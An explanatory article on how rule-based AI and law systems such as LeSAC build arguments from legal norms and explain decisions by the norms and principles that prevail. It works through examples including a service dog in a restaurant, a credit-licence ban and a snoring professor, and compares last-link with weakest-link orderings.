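# Explaining decisions made under legal norms by listing the norms and principles that support them

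## What does it mean to explain a decision made under legal norms?

A legal norm is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows." For example, if a driver exceeds the speed limit, then the driver owes a fine. Explaining a decision by its norms and principles means listing the norms that lead from the facts of a case to the outcome, the general aims those norms serve, and the reasons they took precedence over conflicting norms. Judges do this in their written rulings. Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds formal models of legal reasoning, have automated it with rule-based systems, which store norms as explicit rules, apply them to the description of a case, and can show the user which rules produced the result.

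*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind, which helps police forces and other law enforcement agencies in the European Union determine whether they may share or process personal data. The user fills in a form about the situation. The program then applies rules from the relevant European legislation and suggests whether the action is obligatory, prohibited, permitted or optional. Next to the suggestion, it displays the legal sources of the rules that led to it. This is a simple explanation by norms, but whether it is a good one depends on what people want to know when they ask for the reasons behind a legal decision.

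### Two norms and one dog

A woman with epilepsy arrives at a restaurant in the United States with a dog that detects the onset of her seizures and helps to keep her safe. The county health code bars animals from places that serve food, but the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a federal law, requires businesses to let service animals in. The owner cannot comply with both. Under US law, the owner must let the dog in. According to the government guidance *ADA 2010 Revised Requirements*, places that sell or prepare food must generally allow service animals in their public areas even if state or local health codes prohibit animals there.

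If the owner asks why, "Because of the ADA" is true but does not help much. A more satisfying answer is that this dog is trained for a task connected with the woman's disability, which makes it a service animal, and that the federal rule takes priority over the county's here because it is a federal rule meant to let people with disabilities use the same businesses as everyone else. The owner would probably also want to know what follows from the decision. For instance, the dog may accompany its handler to the table, but the restaurant need not give it a chair or allow anyone to feed it there.

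Most norms have *exceptions*, which are conditions under which the usual conclusion no longer follows. For example, the restaurant may exclude a dog that is not housebroken, or one that is out of control and whose handler does nothing effective about it. *Strict rules* have no exceptions. They are matters of logic or definition, such as the rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. A *principle* is the general legal or ethical aim behind a norm. According to the US Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions about Service Animals and the ADA*, the service-dog rules fall under the principle that businesses make "reasonable modifications" to their policies when people with disabilities need them. An *obligation* is something one must do, such as admitting the dog. A *permission* is something one may do. The restaurant's staff may ask what task the dog performs, but they may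 not demand a certificate.

Here, an *argument* is a chain of rules that leads from accepted facts to a conclusion. Under one rule, the dog's training makes it a service animal, and under another, the restaurant must admit service animals. The health code supplies a *rival argument*, which starts from the facts that the dog is an animal and the restaurant serves food and reaches the incompatible conclusion that the dog must stay outside. A *priority ordering*, which ranks norms or principles, settles the conflict.

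Such rankings are easy to state too broadly. According to the advice page *My county health department has told me*, whenever a local law differs from the ADA, the law that is least restrictive for the person with a disability takes priority. That is right for the restaurant but not for a hotel swimming pool. The Department of Justice says the ADA does not override public health rules that keep dogs out of the water, although the dog may wait on the pool deck. An explanation therefore has to cite the ranking that applies to the conflict at hand, rather than a general rule that disability law overrides health law.

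Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, reduce this sort of conflict to three rules and one preference. Fitted to the restaurant, their scheme looks like this, with an arrow for a norm and ">" for "takes priority over":

- r: trained for a task related to a disability ⇒ service animal
- s: service animal ⇒ admit
- t: animal in a place that serves food ⇒ do not admit
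- s > t

They then point out that a lawyer could give several different things as the explanation of the outcome:

- the winning argument, which grounds the conclusion in the facts;
- the whole body of norms together with all the facts, so that the conflict and its solution are both in view;
- any single fact on which the argument depends, because without it the opposite conclusion would follow;
- either of the rules r and s, because the conclusion fails if one of them is missing;
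- the preference for s over t, without which the two arguments would block each other.

All of these explanations are correct, but they are not equally useful. The winning argument alone leaves out the health code, which is what puzzles the owner. The whole body of norms contains the answer, along with a lot of other material. The preference directly addresses the owner's confusion, but it means little to someone who does not know what a service animal is. So even with only three rules, someone has to choose what the explanation should include.

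### Justifying a decision and explaining it

Rotolo and Sartor distinguish justifying a decision from explaining it by what the person giving the reasons is trying to do. The judge who made the decision, or someone who agrees with it, justifies it by giving reasons to show that it is correct. Explaining the decision means accounting for it from the position of a third party, who may well think it mistaken.

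They divide explanation further, into causal explanation and rational reconstruction. Their example is *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that there is no constitutional right to abortion, reversing its 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*. A causal explanation identifies what moved the judges. It might refer to their political positions, their religious convictions or the presidents who nominated them, and in other cases to a prejudice or a bribe. A rational reconstruction identifies the reasons that make the ruling legally appropriate according to its supporters. For *Dobbs* these include a doctrine about how to interpret the constitution and the view that individual states should decide whether abortion is legal. An opponent of the ruling can reconstruct it fairly and still believe that the reasons against it are stronger.

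Legal theorists draw a related distinction between discovery, the process by which a judge arrives at a view, and the justification that the judge then publishes. Rotolo and Sartor argue that a full record of discovery would not be the best explanation, because much of the process is unconscious and some of it consists of wrong turns that have no bearing on whether the result is acceptable. The two processes still influence each other. A judge who cannot find a convincing justification for an outcome may have to give it up.

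On this account, justification and rational reconstruction have the same structure. Both present the arguments for and against the outcome and the grounds on which the supporting arguments prevail. They differ in purpose, specifically in whose beliefs determine which arguments prevail. A lawyer regards a judge's decision as justified if the reasons that prevail under the lawyer's own beliefs and commitments support it. Explaining the decision requires support from the reasons that prevail under the judge's beliefs and commitments instead. A computer system can use one list of norms for both purposes. An agency that endorses the rules can offer the list as a justification, and an outsider who doubts them can read it as a reconstruction.

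Other writers distinguish explanation from justification differently. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, treats a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, similarly say that explanations describe how a system reached a decision, while justifications give reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. They add that neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation nor its AI Act defines an explanation or explicitly requires a justification.

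Part of this disagreement is about words. What Tajouri and colleagues call an explanation is close to a causal explanation in Rotolo and Sartor's sense, with a machine in place of the judge. The substantive disagreement is about the audience. Rotolo and Sartor test a justification against the beliefs of the person who gives it, while Tajouri and colleagues require that the people who receive the decision see it as justified. A restaurant owner could follow every step from the dog's training to the duty to admit it and still see no good reason why a federal rule should displace the county's. The list would then meet Rotolo and Sartor's test but not Tajouri and colleagues' requirement.

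Several recent works treat the recipient's need for reasons as the more important one. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people subject to automated decisions need justifications as well as descriptions of the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest it than access to the algorithm's inner workings. These are arguments of principle about what people should receive, and they don't establish whether people understand the justifications they are given. Both give some support to explanation by norms, since a norm, unlike a numerical weight, can be a reason to think a decision correct.

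### Explanations taken from the reasoning and explanations built afterwards

The numerical weights come from a different type of system. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a neural network to estimate the risk that an applicant will default on a loan. Nobody can follow the network's calculation, so the bank uses a method called LIME, which generates slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's output for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In the example, recent defaults receive a weight of 0.7, income −0.3 and age 0.2, and the bank can tell the applicant that the defaults mattered most. However, these weights are part of the weighted sum, which approximates the network's behaviour for applications very similar to this one and does not necessarily reflect its overall logic. Tajouri and colleagues call such explanations post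 hoc, in contrast to explanations by design, which come from a model that people can read and usually represent the decision process more accurately.

The same contrast exists for legal arguments. Rotolo and Sartor observe that when a system reasons with explicit rules, the explanation can consist of the inferences that determined the outcome. For an opaque model, someone has to construct a parallel legal argument to imitate the hidden process, which still requires a separate stock of rules and concepts. Suppose a neural network had learned from old complaint files that dogs in harnesses usually get in, and someone placed the full ADA argument next to its output. The argument would be a sound reason for admitting the dog, but it would misstate how the network reached its answer.

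Bouche-Pillon and colleagues' system takes its explanations from its reasoning. Applicability rules establish whether an article of law concerns the situation, compliance rules contain the obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and exception rules determine when one rule prevails over another. If the compliance rules that apply all support the same conclusion, the user receives that conclusion with its legal sources. If no rule applies, the program requests more information. If the rules support opposite conclusions, as they would in the restaurant case without the preference for the ADA, the program records the conflict for an expert. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect such contradictions to come mostly from badly encoded rules or missing exceptions.

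Bouche-Pillon and colleagues note that a purely logical engine outputs only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so they had to add a separate module to produce the justification.

A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the law. The restaurant owner on the advice page had heard from the county health department that only a "guide dog in harness" has a right to enter, but following that advice would violate the ADA. A rule-based system with the county's version in its memory would turn away the woman with epilepsy and accurately display the mistaken norm behind the refusal, so a lawyer could at least find the mistake.

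Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes and showing it to a person is causal attribution, which is not by itself an explanation. Users might work out an explanation from the chain, but Miller thinks it unreasonable to expect this of lay users for most AI models. The same objection applies to a printout of every rule that fired, even if the printout is faithful.

### What Yu and Lu ask of an explanation

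Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, try to specify what the printout should contain. Their system, LeSAC, builds arguments from legal norms and assigns principles to those norms. They have a particular user in mind, the designer of an autonomous vehicle. A party to a lawsuit needs legal reasons after something has gone wrong, whereas a designer needs them while the vehicle is still on the drawing board, to show regulators and the public that its behaviour will respect the law. Yu and Lu ask that an explanation for this purpose include:

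- the core reasoning behind the action that the system accepts;
- the reasons for rejecting the alternatives, especially those that conflict with it;
- the legal or ethical principles and values that justify the action, such as putting life before property;
- a clear statement of the resulting rights and obligations, so that the reader knows what is required, optional or prohibited.

The answer to the restaurant owner had all of these elements. Yu and Lu's own example shows why an explanation needs the principles. A car with a driver and a pet dog inside has an accident, and the law protects the driver first. One explanation is that human safety comes before that of pets, which the law classes as property. If an automated driving system replaces the driver, the norm "protect the driver" might still seem to apply, but the reason for it is gone, because the system is neither a citizen nor alive.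 Somebody who had only the norm could miss this, but somebody who also had the principle would easily see that the old explanation no longer works and that the law needs a new one.

The demand for rights and obligations responds to a problem in turning statutes into code. Human readers can tell "you ought to" from "you can refrain from", but Yu and Lu warn that this difference may disappear when programmers write instructions for a machine. They therefore write obligation and permission as separate operators in the formal language, O and P, and link them by the rule that an action is obligatory exactly when omitting it is not permitted. In the restaurant example, the owner could not tell from the output "admit the dog" alone whether this is a duty or a favour.

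Yu and Lu start from Miller's survey of more than 250 publications, which had four main findings about how people explain things to each other in everyday life. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, so their explanations are contrastive. They select only one or two of the causes. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also explain as part of a social exchange, in which the speaker considers what the listener already believes.

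Yu and Lu first restate these findings for law, then replace them with their own list, which does not match the findings item by item. The list keeps contrast by requiring reasons against the alternatives, and keeps selection, less clearly, in the word "core". Outside the list, they turn the finding about probabilities into a warning that designers should not rely on statistics alone, because these will not earn trust in a new and untested technology. Miller's somewhat different point was that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a causal explanation comes with it. Yu and Lu also add principles and duties for the legal setting, where an explanation has to show that an action was allowed or required as well as how it came about.

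Yu and Lu's account reflects the social finding least. Their restatement of it for law mentions the parties' beliefs, and the appeal to shared values in their final list may be what remains of it. For Miller, however, the listener's beliefs help determine what belongs in the explanation, and the listener can reply. Hulstijn and Van der Torre (2023), in *What should I do and why?*, likewise observe that people typically ask for explanations and justifications in a dialogue. Yu and Lu settle the basic contents before anyone asks a question, although their system can return further elements on request. An owner who knows the ADA well and is unsure only about the swimming pool would therefore start with the same kinds of information as one who has never heard of a service animal.

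## How does a rule-based system build arguments from norms and decide which ones stand?

An explanation by norms can list only what the system has used, so it depends on which arguments the system builds and which it accepts. LeSAC builds its arguments following ASPIC+, a general framework for combining strict rules with rules that have exceptions. Modgil and Prakken (2018) extend and defend this framework in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*. LeSAC's test for accepting arguments is based on Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of abstract argumentation, in which acceptance depends only on which arguments attack which, not on what they contain.

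### Forming arguments

Yu and Lu define a LeSAC as a list of five parts, (𝓛, 𝓡, 𝓚, 𝓟, prin):

- 𝓛 is the formal language for writing facts, norms and conclusions, including the operators O and P;
- 𝓡 is the set of rules, which divides into strict rules (written with →) and norms (written with ⇒);
- 𝓚 is the set of accepted facts, which the system treats as settled;
- 𝓟 is the set of principles;
- prin is a function that assigns one principle to each norm.

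Several norms can share a principle. Yu and Lu (2022) describe a forerunner of the system in *An Argumentation-Based Legal Reasoning Approach for DL-Ontology*, where they call the principle behind a norm its primary legal principle. Only norms have a rank, since strict rules are never overridden.

The simplest argument is a single accepted fact, which is also its own conclusion. Every other argument extends existing ones by applying a strict rule or a norm. The program may apply the rule or norm if the conclusions of the existing arguments satisfy its conditions, and it then adds the new conclusion. In the restaurant case from the previous section, the dog's training is an accepted fact. Two norms lead from it to O(admit), the obligation to admit the dog, and a strict rule then leads to P(admit).

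For each argument, the program records the facts, norms, strict rules, conclusion and *sub-arguments* (the argument itself and all the shorter arguments inside it). An explanation later draws on these records.

### Attack, defeat and defence

An argument *attacks* another when its conclusion conflicts with the conclusion of a norm somewhere in the other argument. Two conclusions conflict if they contradict each other, as "banned" and "not banned" do, or if together they imply a contradiction. Two obligations, such as a duty to swerve left and a duty to swerve right, also conflict if nobody could fulfil both in the circumstances.

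An attack must target the conclusion of a norm. LeSAC does not allow attacks on accepted facts, and a strict step cannot fail, so anyone who rejects the result of a strict step has to attack one of the norms that led to it. The attacking argument, in turn, attacks only through its final conclusion. Modgil and Prakken illustrate this with a bird called Tweety. If someone argues that Tweety flies because birds fly, the natural reply is that Tweety is a penguin and penguins do not fly. Inferring further that Tweety has no wings would add nothing to the objection. If such extensions counted as separate attacks, a system with the full power of classical logic would have infinitely many of them.

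An attack succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker than its target. A successful attack is called a *defeat*. For now, an argument is as strong as the last norm in it. If two arguments attack each other and neither is weaker, each defeats the other.

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it contains a defeater for everything that defeats that argument. A *complete extension* is a set that meets three conditions:

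- no member defeats another member;
- the set defends all its members;
- the set contains every argument that it defends.

Yu and Lu count an argument as accepted with respect to a complete extension if it belongs to that extension. There may be more than one complete extension, but the smallest, called the *grounded extension*, is easy to construct. *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2018) gives the procedure, which goes back to Dung. It starts with the arguments that nothing defeats, adds every argument that these defend, and repeats until there is nothing to add.

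### An insolvent person with a credit licence

Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, use a small law on credit activities as their example. The law forbids these activities by default, allows them with a licence, forbids them to anyone who is banned, and bans people who become insolvent. In LeSAC's notation, the norms and their ranking look like this:

- s1: ⊤ ⇒ O(¬credit)
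- s2: licensed ⇒ P(credit)
- s4: banned ⇒ O(¬credit)
- s5: insolvent ⇒ banned
- s2 > s1 and s4 > s2

Here O(¬credit) is a prohibition, written as an obligation to refrain from credit activity. The sign ⊤ stands for something that is always true. Beirlaen and Straßer use it to write norms that have no conditions, and it allows s1 to produce an argument in every case. The missing s3 is about people who act for a licensed principal and plays no role here. Di Florio and colleagues write the conclusions without O and P, and they rank the norms themselves, whereas LeSAC ranks principles. The difference in ranking disappears if each norm has its own principle.

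Suppose that a person has a licence and is insolvent. Leaving aside further strict steps, the program can build seven arguments.

| Argument | Steps | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial fact | ⊤ | yes |
| Licence fact | licensed | yes |
| Insolvency fact | insolvent | yes |
| Status argument | insolvent ⇒ banned | yes |
| Ban argument | insolvent ⇒ banned ⇒ O(¬credit) | yes |
| Licence argument | licensed ⇒ P(credit) | no |
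| Default argument | ⊤ ⇒ O(¬credit) | yes |

The ban argument and the licence argument attack each other, since the same activity cannot be both forbidden and permitted. The ban argument defeats the licence argument, and not the reverse, because it ends in s4, which outranks s2. The licence argument also conflicts with the default argument and defeats it, because s2 outranks s1.

The first round puts into the extension every argument that nothing defeats: the three facts, the status argument and the ban argument. Only the licence argument defeats the default argument, and the ban argument defeats the licence argument. The ban argument therefore defends the default argument, which joins the extension in the second round. Nothing defends the licence argument, so it stays out. The third round adds nothing, and in this case there is no other complete extension.

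Two accepted arguments support the prohibition, but they are not equally informative. "Credit activity is forbidden by default" would baffle someone who holds a licence, because a licence normally displaces the default. The default argument stands in this case only because the ban has removed the licence argument. If the person were no longer insolvent, the ban argument would disappear and the licence would prevail over the default. If the licence expired instead, the default argument would stand even without the ban, because no licence argument would attack it.

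Di Florio and colleagues do not include the default argument in their list for this case. Their system would not accept it anyway because, unlike LeSAC, it requires accepted arguments to attack a rival at some step before its conclusion. The licence argument's only earlier step is the fact that the person is licensed, which cannot be attacked. The ban argument still establishes the prohibition, so both systems reach the same outcome, but LeSAC has one more argument available to explain it.

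The outcome in this example depends on the ranking. Without the preference for s4 over s2, the ban argument and the licence argument would defeat each other, and there would be three complete extensions. One would forbid credit activity, one would permit it, and the smallest would contain neither conclusion. A *sceptical* system would accept only conclusions that belong to every extension, while a *credulous* one would accept any conclusion that belongs to at least one.

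Yu and Lu add a different remedy, intended only for ties in which two obligations cannot both be fulfilled and the legal and ethical principles do not decide between them. The designer may enter a preference for one of the actions as an accepted fact, and a strict rule then cancels the obligation to perform the other.

### Objections that a norm does not apply

One can object to an argument by claiming only that a rule it uses does not apply in this case, without supporting the opposite conclusion. In ASPIC+ this is an *undercutting* attack. Each rule that can have exceptions has a name, and the conclusion of the attacking argument is that the named rule does not apply. Modgil and Prakken use an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, so one infers that it is red, but then learns that a red light is shining on it. The light removes the reason for thinking that the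 object is red, but is not evidence that it has some other colour.

Undercutting attacks in ASPIC+ succeed regardless of the ranking. Yu and Lu's 2022 system included them, but LeSAC does not. Yu and Lu argue that in a legal dispute, anyone who claims that a norm does not apply must give reasons, and that an attack which bypasses preferences "seems to be groundless in legal contexts." They propose that, to disable the norm α ⇒ β, the designer instead add the contrary norm α ⇒ ¬β and assign it a principle that ranks strictly higher.

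Taken literally, this replacement gives the new norm the same condition as the old one, so it would override the old norm every time, not only in the exceptional case. An exception needs an additional condition, as in α and γ ⇒ ¬β. With that correction, the method works well for many legal exceptions, such as the ban in the credit law, which supports the opposite of what the licence supports, and the rule that a restaurant may exclude a service dog that is out of control.

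The method works less well when the law merely withdraws a norm. Suppose that s5, the norm that bans insolvent people, does not cover insolvencies declared abroad, and a separate norm bans anyone convicted of fraud. Someone who is insolvent abroad and has been convicted of fraud should be banned. An undercutting attack gives this result, because it disables s5 and leaves the fraud norm alone. The contrary norm would be "insolvent and declared abroad ⇒ not banned", which conflicts with both s5 and the fraud norm. If it outranks the fraud norm, the person is not banned, and if neither outranks the other, the system reaches no definite answer. The designer can rank the fraud norm higher, but would have to make a similar decision for every other norm that can lead to a ban. The contrary norm also misstates the law, which does not exempt people who are insolvent abroad from bans in general.

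Modgil and Prakken also answer the charge of groundlessness. They hold that an undercutting argument already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so a ranking that overruled the attack would contradict that preference. The undercutting argument still needs its own premises and rules, and if an opponent attacks its conclusion, preferences decide the result. A lawyer who says that s5 does not cover foreign insolvencies would therefore have to show why.

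Yu and Lu represent every exception as a norm with a principle and a rank, so an explanation can show which aim took precedence. An undercutting attack supplies no such ranking. That is a good reason to write exceptions as contrary norms when the law itself does so, but it does not make contrary norms and undercutting attacks equivalent. In *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025) also leave undercutting out of a later system, although they once again allow attacks on accepted facts.

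### What the reader of an explanation can rely on

In 2007, Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed conditions, known as *rationality postulates*, that any argumentation system based on rules should satisfy. Yu and Lu set out to prove four of them for every complete extension of a well-defined LeSAC:

- *Sub-argument closure*: if the system accepts an argument, it accepts all its sub-arguments.
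- *Closure under strict rules*: if a conclusion follows by strict rules from accepted conclusions, the system accepts it as well.
- *Direct consistency*: no two accepted conclusions conflict.
- *Indirect consistency*: no conflict follows by strict rules from the accepted conclusions.

Sub-argument closure guarantees that an accepted explanation does not rest on a step the system has rejected. Whether LeSAC provides this depends on how it defines defeat. Suppose that under a further norm, s6, a person whose debts a court has discharged is not banned, and that s6 outranks s5 but ranks below s4. For someone who has been insolvent and then discharged, s6 defeats the status argument, which ends in s5. The ban argument contains the status argument but ends in s4. Yu and Lu's definition compares an attacker with the whole argument it attacks. The attack on the ban argument then fails, and the system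 forbids credit activity because of a ban it has rejected. Modgil and Prakken instead compare the attacker with the sub-argument under attack, so the attack succeeds and a licensed person may resume credit activity. Yu and Lu's proof of sub-argument closure works only if LeSAC uses Modgil and Prakken's comparison, so that is the sensible way to read the definition.

Closure under strict rules lets the reader draw logical consequences from an explanation without asking the system to confirm them. A restaurant owner who learns that admitting the dog is obligatory can safely conclude that it is permitted.

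Direct consistency means that the reader will not find the same action both required and forbidden. Modgil and Prakken discuss a case that appears to threaten it. An expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and is therefore expensive, and a three-year-old argues that it is not a Stradivarius. The child's argument is weaker, so its attack on the expert's argument fails. The expert's final conclusion, that the violin is expensive, does not contradict the child's. If these were the only two arguments, the system would accept both, even though they disagree about who made the violin. The program avoids this by also building the expert's sub-argument that the violin is a Stradivarius, which defeats the child's argument. To guarantee direct consistency, the program must therefore consider every argument that the rules allow.

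Indirect consistency covers conflicts that appear only when several conclusions are combined. For example, one norm may require a restaurant to admit the dog, another to admit a guest with a severe dog allergy, and a third to seat everyone in one room. The restaurant can fulfill any two of these duties, but not all three. From the first two, a strict rule derives that the restaurant must not use a single room, which attacks the third. The third duty cannot attack that conclusion, because the conclusion follows by a strict rule. Yu and Lu therefore require the strict rules to be *closed under transposition*. This means that if two of the duties rule out the third, there are also strict rules by which each of the other pairs rules out the remaining duty. Any of the three norms can then be attacked, and the ranking determines which one is set aside.

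The proof also requires the accepted facts to be consistent with one another, including everything that follows from them by strict rules. If one register lists a person as licensed and another lists the same person as unlicensed, someone has to resolve the conflict before the facts enter LeSAC. The proof further requires that when two conclusions conflict, at least one comes directly from a norm, so that one can be given up.

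Restricting attacks to the conclusions of norms also affects closure and consistency. According to the *Technical Report of "Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal"* (2020), ASPIC+, which has this restriction, satisfies both properties under all the standard ways of choosing extensions based on Dung's idea of defence. A variant that also allows attacks on the results of strict steps satisfies closure and indirect consistency only for the grounded extension.

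The four postulates do not stop a conflict in one area of law from affecting another. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a program stores the credit law together with the restaurant's rules and uses all of classical logic as its strict rules. It can combine the licence argument with the ban argument and derive from their contradictory conclusions that the restaurant must turn the dog away. This absurd argument defeats the argument for admitting the dog unless the ranking makes the absurd one weaker.

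The ban argument could defend the dog's admission, since it defeats the licence argument inside the absurd one, but the program can also derive "not banned" from the same contradiction, which defeats the ban argument. Only the facts and their logical consequences then have no defeaters, and none of them can defeat the absurd arguments. The grounded extension therefore contains neither the prohibition on credit activity nor the duty to admit the dog. A larger complete extension contains both, so the answer depends on which extension the system uses. Yu and Lu's case studies avoid this problem because they list only the few strict rules that each case needs.

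Two further postulates, *non-interference* and *crash resistance*, are meant to exclude such effects. One approach is to delete all arguments that contradict themselves. According to the 2020 technical report, this violates closure when arguments have preferences. Its remedy is to combine the deletion with Deductive ASPIC−, a system that allows attacks on the results of strict steps but still satisfies closure and consistency. The combination can satisfy closure and both further postulates, even with preferences.

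## Why does the explanation name the last norm applied and the principle behind it?

LeSAC's explanations give the principle behind only the last norm in an argument, because the rank of that principle decides whether the argument prevails in a conflict. Other systems compare all the norms in both arguments, which can reverse the outcome and therefore change the explanation.

### Last norms and last principles

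If an argument ends in a norm, that norm is its last norm. In the credit law, for example, the last norm of the ban argument is s4. If an argument ends in a strict rule, one has to look further back. Yu and Lu define the set of last norms of an argument A as follows:

- LastNorms(A) is empty if A uses no norms;
- LastNorms(A) contains only the final norm if A ends in a norm;
- LastNorms(A) = LastNorms(A₁) ∪ … ∪ LastNorms(Aₙ) if A ends in a strict rule applied to the arguments A₁, …, Aₙ.

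The *last principles*, LastPrin(A), are the principles that the system assigns to these norms.

When a strict rule derives the permission to admit a service dog from the obligation to admit it, the last norm is still the one that requires admission. An argument has several last norms when a strict rule combines the results of different norms. For example, the restaurant's duty to admit the dog and its duty to admit the guest with the allergy together ruled out seating everyone in one room. That argument has two last norms, and it has two last principles unless both norms serve the same one, such as equal access.

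An argument is weaker than its rival if its last principles rank below the rival's. (Yu and Lu's published definition reverses the two sets, which would let the lower-ranked principle prevail, contrary to their own examples.) An argument that uses no norms outranks every argument that uses them.

### The snoring professor

Comparing only the last norms is called *last link*. The alternative, *weakest link*, compares all the norms, so that a chain of norms is only as strong as the lowest-ranked one. *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the philosopher John Pollock, who used it in 1995 to measure the strength of arguments, and quotes a similar remark from 1786 about chains of reasoning.

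They contrast the two methods with an example from Modgil and Prakken about a professor who snores in the university library. With a higher number for a higher rank, the norms are:

- snores ⇒ misbehaves (rank 1)
- misbehaves ⇒ access denied (rank 3)
- professor ⇒ access not denied (rank 2)

The argument for denying access uses a norm of rank 1 and then one of rank 3. The opposing argument uses one norm of rank 2. The last-link principle compares 3 with 2, so the professor has to leave, while the weakest-link principle compares 1 with 2, so the professor may stay.

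Suppose the norm about misbehaviour serves the principle of keeping the library quiet, and the norm about professors serves the principle of supporting research. The library would then explain its decision by the need for quiet under last link, and by the need to support research under weakest link.

Nothing attacks the claim that the professor misbehaves, so the system accepts it under both methods. Under weakest link, the system still grants access, even though it ranks the norm against misbehaviour above the norm for professors, because a classification that nobody has contested has a low rank.

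Yu and Lu let designers use weakest link by replacing LastPrin in the definition of strength with Prin, the set of all principles behind an argument's norms. However, their definition of an explanation would still list only the last principles. The professor's explanation would then include the principle of research, which ranks below the opposing need for quiet, but not the low-ranked norm that decided the outcome. A designer who changes the method of comparison would also have to change what the explanation lists.

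### A tie in the credit law

Weakest link also depends on rankings that last link does not need. Under last link, the credit law forbids credit activity because s4 outranks s2, the last norm of the licence argument. Di Florio and colleagues' system produces the prohibition in the same way, because it compares only the top rules of two arguments.

Weakest link also takes into account s5, which bans insolvent people and has no rank relative to any other norm. The ban argument would be weaker if s4 or s5 ranked below s2, but neither does. The licence argument would be weaker if s2 ranked below both s4 and s5, but it ranks below only s4. Neither argument is weaker, so they defeat each other, and the grounded extension contains neither the prohibition nor the permission.

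To break the tie, the designer would have to rank s5 against s2, although the two norms do not conflict. Norm s5 determines who is banned, and s2 gives licence holders a permission. If the designer ranked s5 below s2, the licence would prevail, and a person the system classifies as banned could continue to lend.

### Elitist and democratic comparison

The comparison that produced this tie is called *elitist*. It judges a set of norms or principles by its lowest-ranked member. The other common method, *democratic* comparison, gives more weight to the highest-ranked one. For two non-empty sets Γ and Γ′, the definitions are:

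- Elitist: Γ is weaker than Γ′ if some member of Γ ranks below every member of Γ′.
- Democratic: Γ is weaker than Γ′ if every member of Γ ranks below some member of Γ′.

The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose one argument uses norms of ranks 1 and 4, and another uses norms of ranks 2 and 3. The first is weaker under elitist comparison, because 1 is below both 2 and 3, but the second is weaker under democratic comparison, because both its norms are below 4. In the credit law, democratic comparison breaks the tie in favour of the ban, because it is enough that s2 ranks below s4.

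If each argument has only one last norm, the two methods agree under last link. They can differ when a strict rule combines several norms. The restaurant cannot fulfil all three of its duties. Suppose admitting the dog has rank 3, admitting the guest with the allergy has rank 2, and seating everyone in one room has rank 1.

Under elitist comparison, the duty to use one room is set aside because the two duties of admission together defeat it. Any argument that relies on the duty to use one room is too weak to defeat either duty of admission.

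Under democratic comparison, the restaurant must admit the dog, but the system does not determine whether it should then admit the guest or keep to one room. The duties to admit the dog and to use one room together imply, by a strict rule, that the restaurant must not admit the guest. This argument relies on the lowest-ranked duty, but it does not count as weaker than the duty to admit the guest because it also relies on the higher-ranked duty to admit the dog, so its attack succeeds. The high rank of the duty to admit the dog thus protects the unrelated duty to use one room, which would be difficult to justify to the guest.

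Yu and Lu allow both methods. Modgil and Prakken prove that elitist and democratic comparison both yield what they call *reasonable* orderings of arguments, with either last link or weakest link. A reasonable ordering is one of the conditions under which their system satisfies the four rationality postulates, so the postulates do not help a designer choose among the four combinations.

### The case for last link

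Yu and Lu say little about why they chose last link, except that it is usually regarded as more reasonable for norms. Their case studies do not really test this choice. In one, the only passenger of an autonomous vehicle has to stay sober, and in another, a vehicle must not brake hard for a dog because this could endanger the passenger. Weakest link would lead to the same conclusions under the rankings that Yu and Lu give.

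Modgil and Prakken give a fuller argument, which Pardo and colleagues summarise. Obligations depend on factual claims, but the strength of those claims should not decide a conflict between two obligations. The claims only need to be strong enough for the system to accept them. Once the library accepts that the professor has misbehaved, the remaining question is whether people who misbehave lose access even if they are professors, and only the two norms about access are relevant to that question.

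Modgil and Prakken prefer weakest link for ordinary factual reasoning. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a case that has the same form as the professor's. People born in Scotland are normally Scottish, Scots normally like whisky, and fitness lovers normally do not. The question is whether a fitness lover born in Scotland likes whisky. Here the ranks reflect how reliable the generalisations are, and any doubt about whether the person is Scottish carries over to the conclusion that the person likes whisky.

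So the choice depends on what a rank measures. LeSAC ranks principles mostly by importance, for example that of citizens' lives compared with property. Serving a less important aim doesn't make a norm more likely to be wrong, and there is no obvious reason for its low rank to weaken everything that follows from it, so last link is a good default for LeSAC.

Dung has offered another argument, based on a condition called *credulous cumulativity*. If a system accepts a conclusion and someone then confirms it as a fact, the other conclusions accepted with it should still stand. Weakest link violates this condition in a case about a university dean:

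- dean → administrator
- dean ⇒ professor (rank 1)
- professor ⇒ teaches (rank 3)
- administrator ⇒ does not teach (rank 2)

Under weakest link, the dean does not teach, because the argument for teaching depends on the norm of rank 1. If the university then confirms that the dean is a professor, which the system had already accepted, the argument no longer needs that norm, and the answer changes to "teaches." Under last link, the dean teaches before and after the confirmation.

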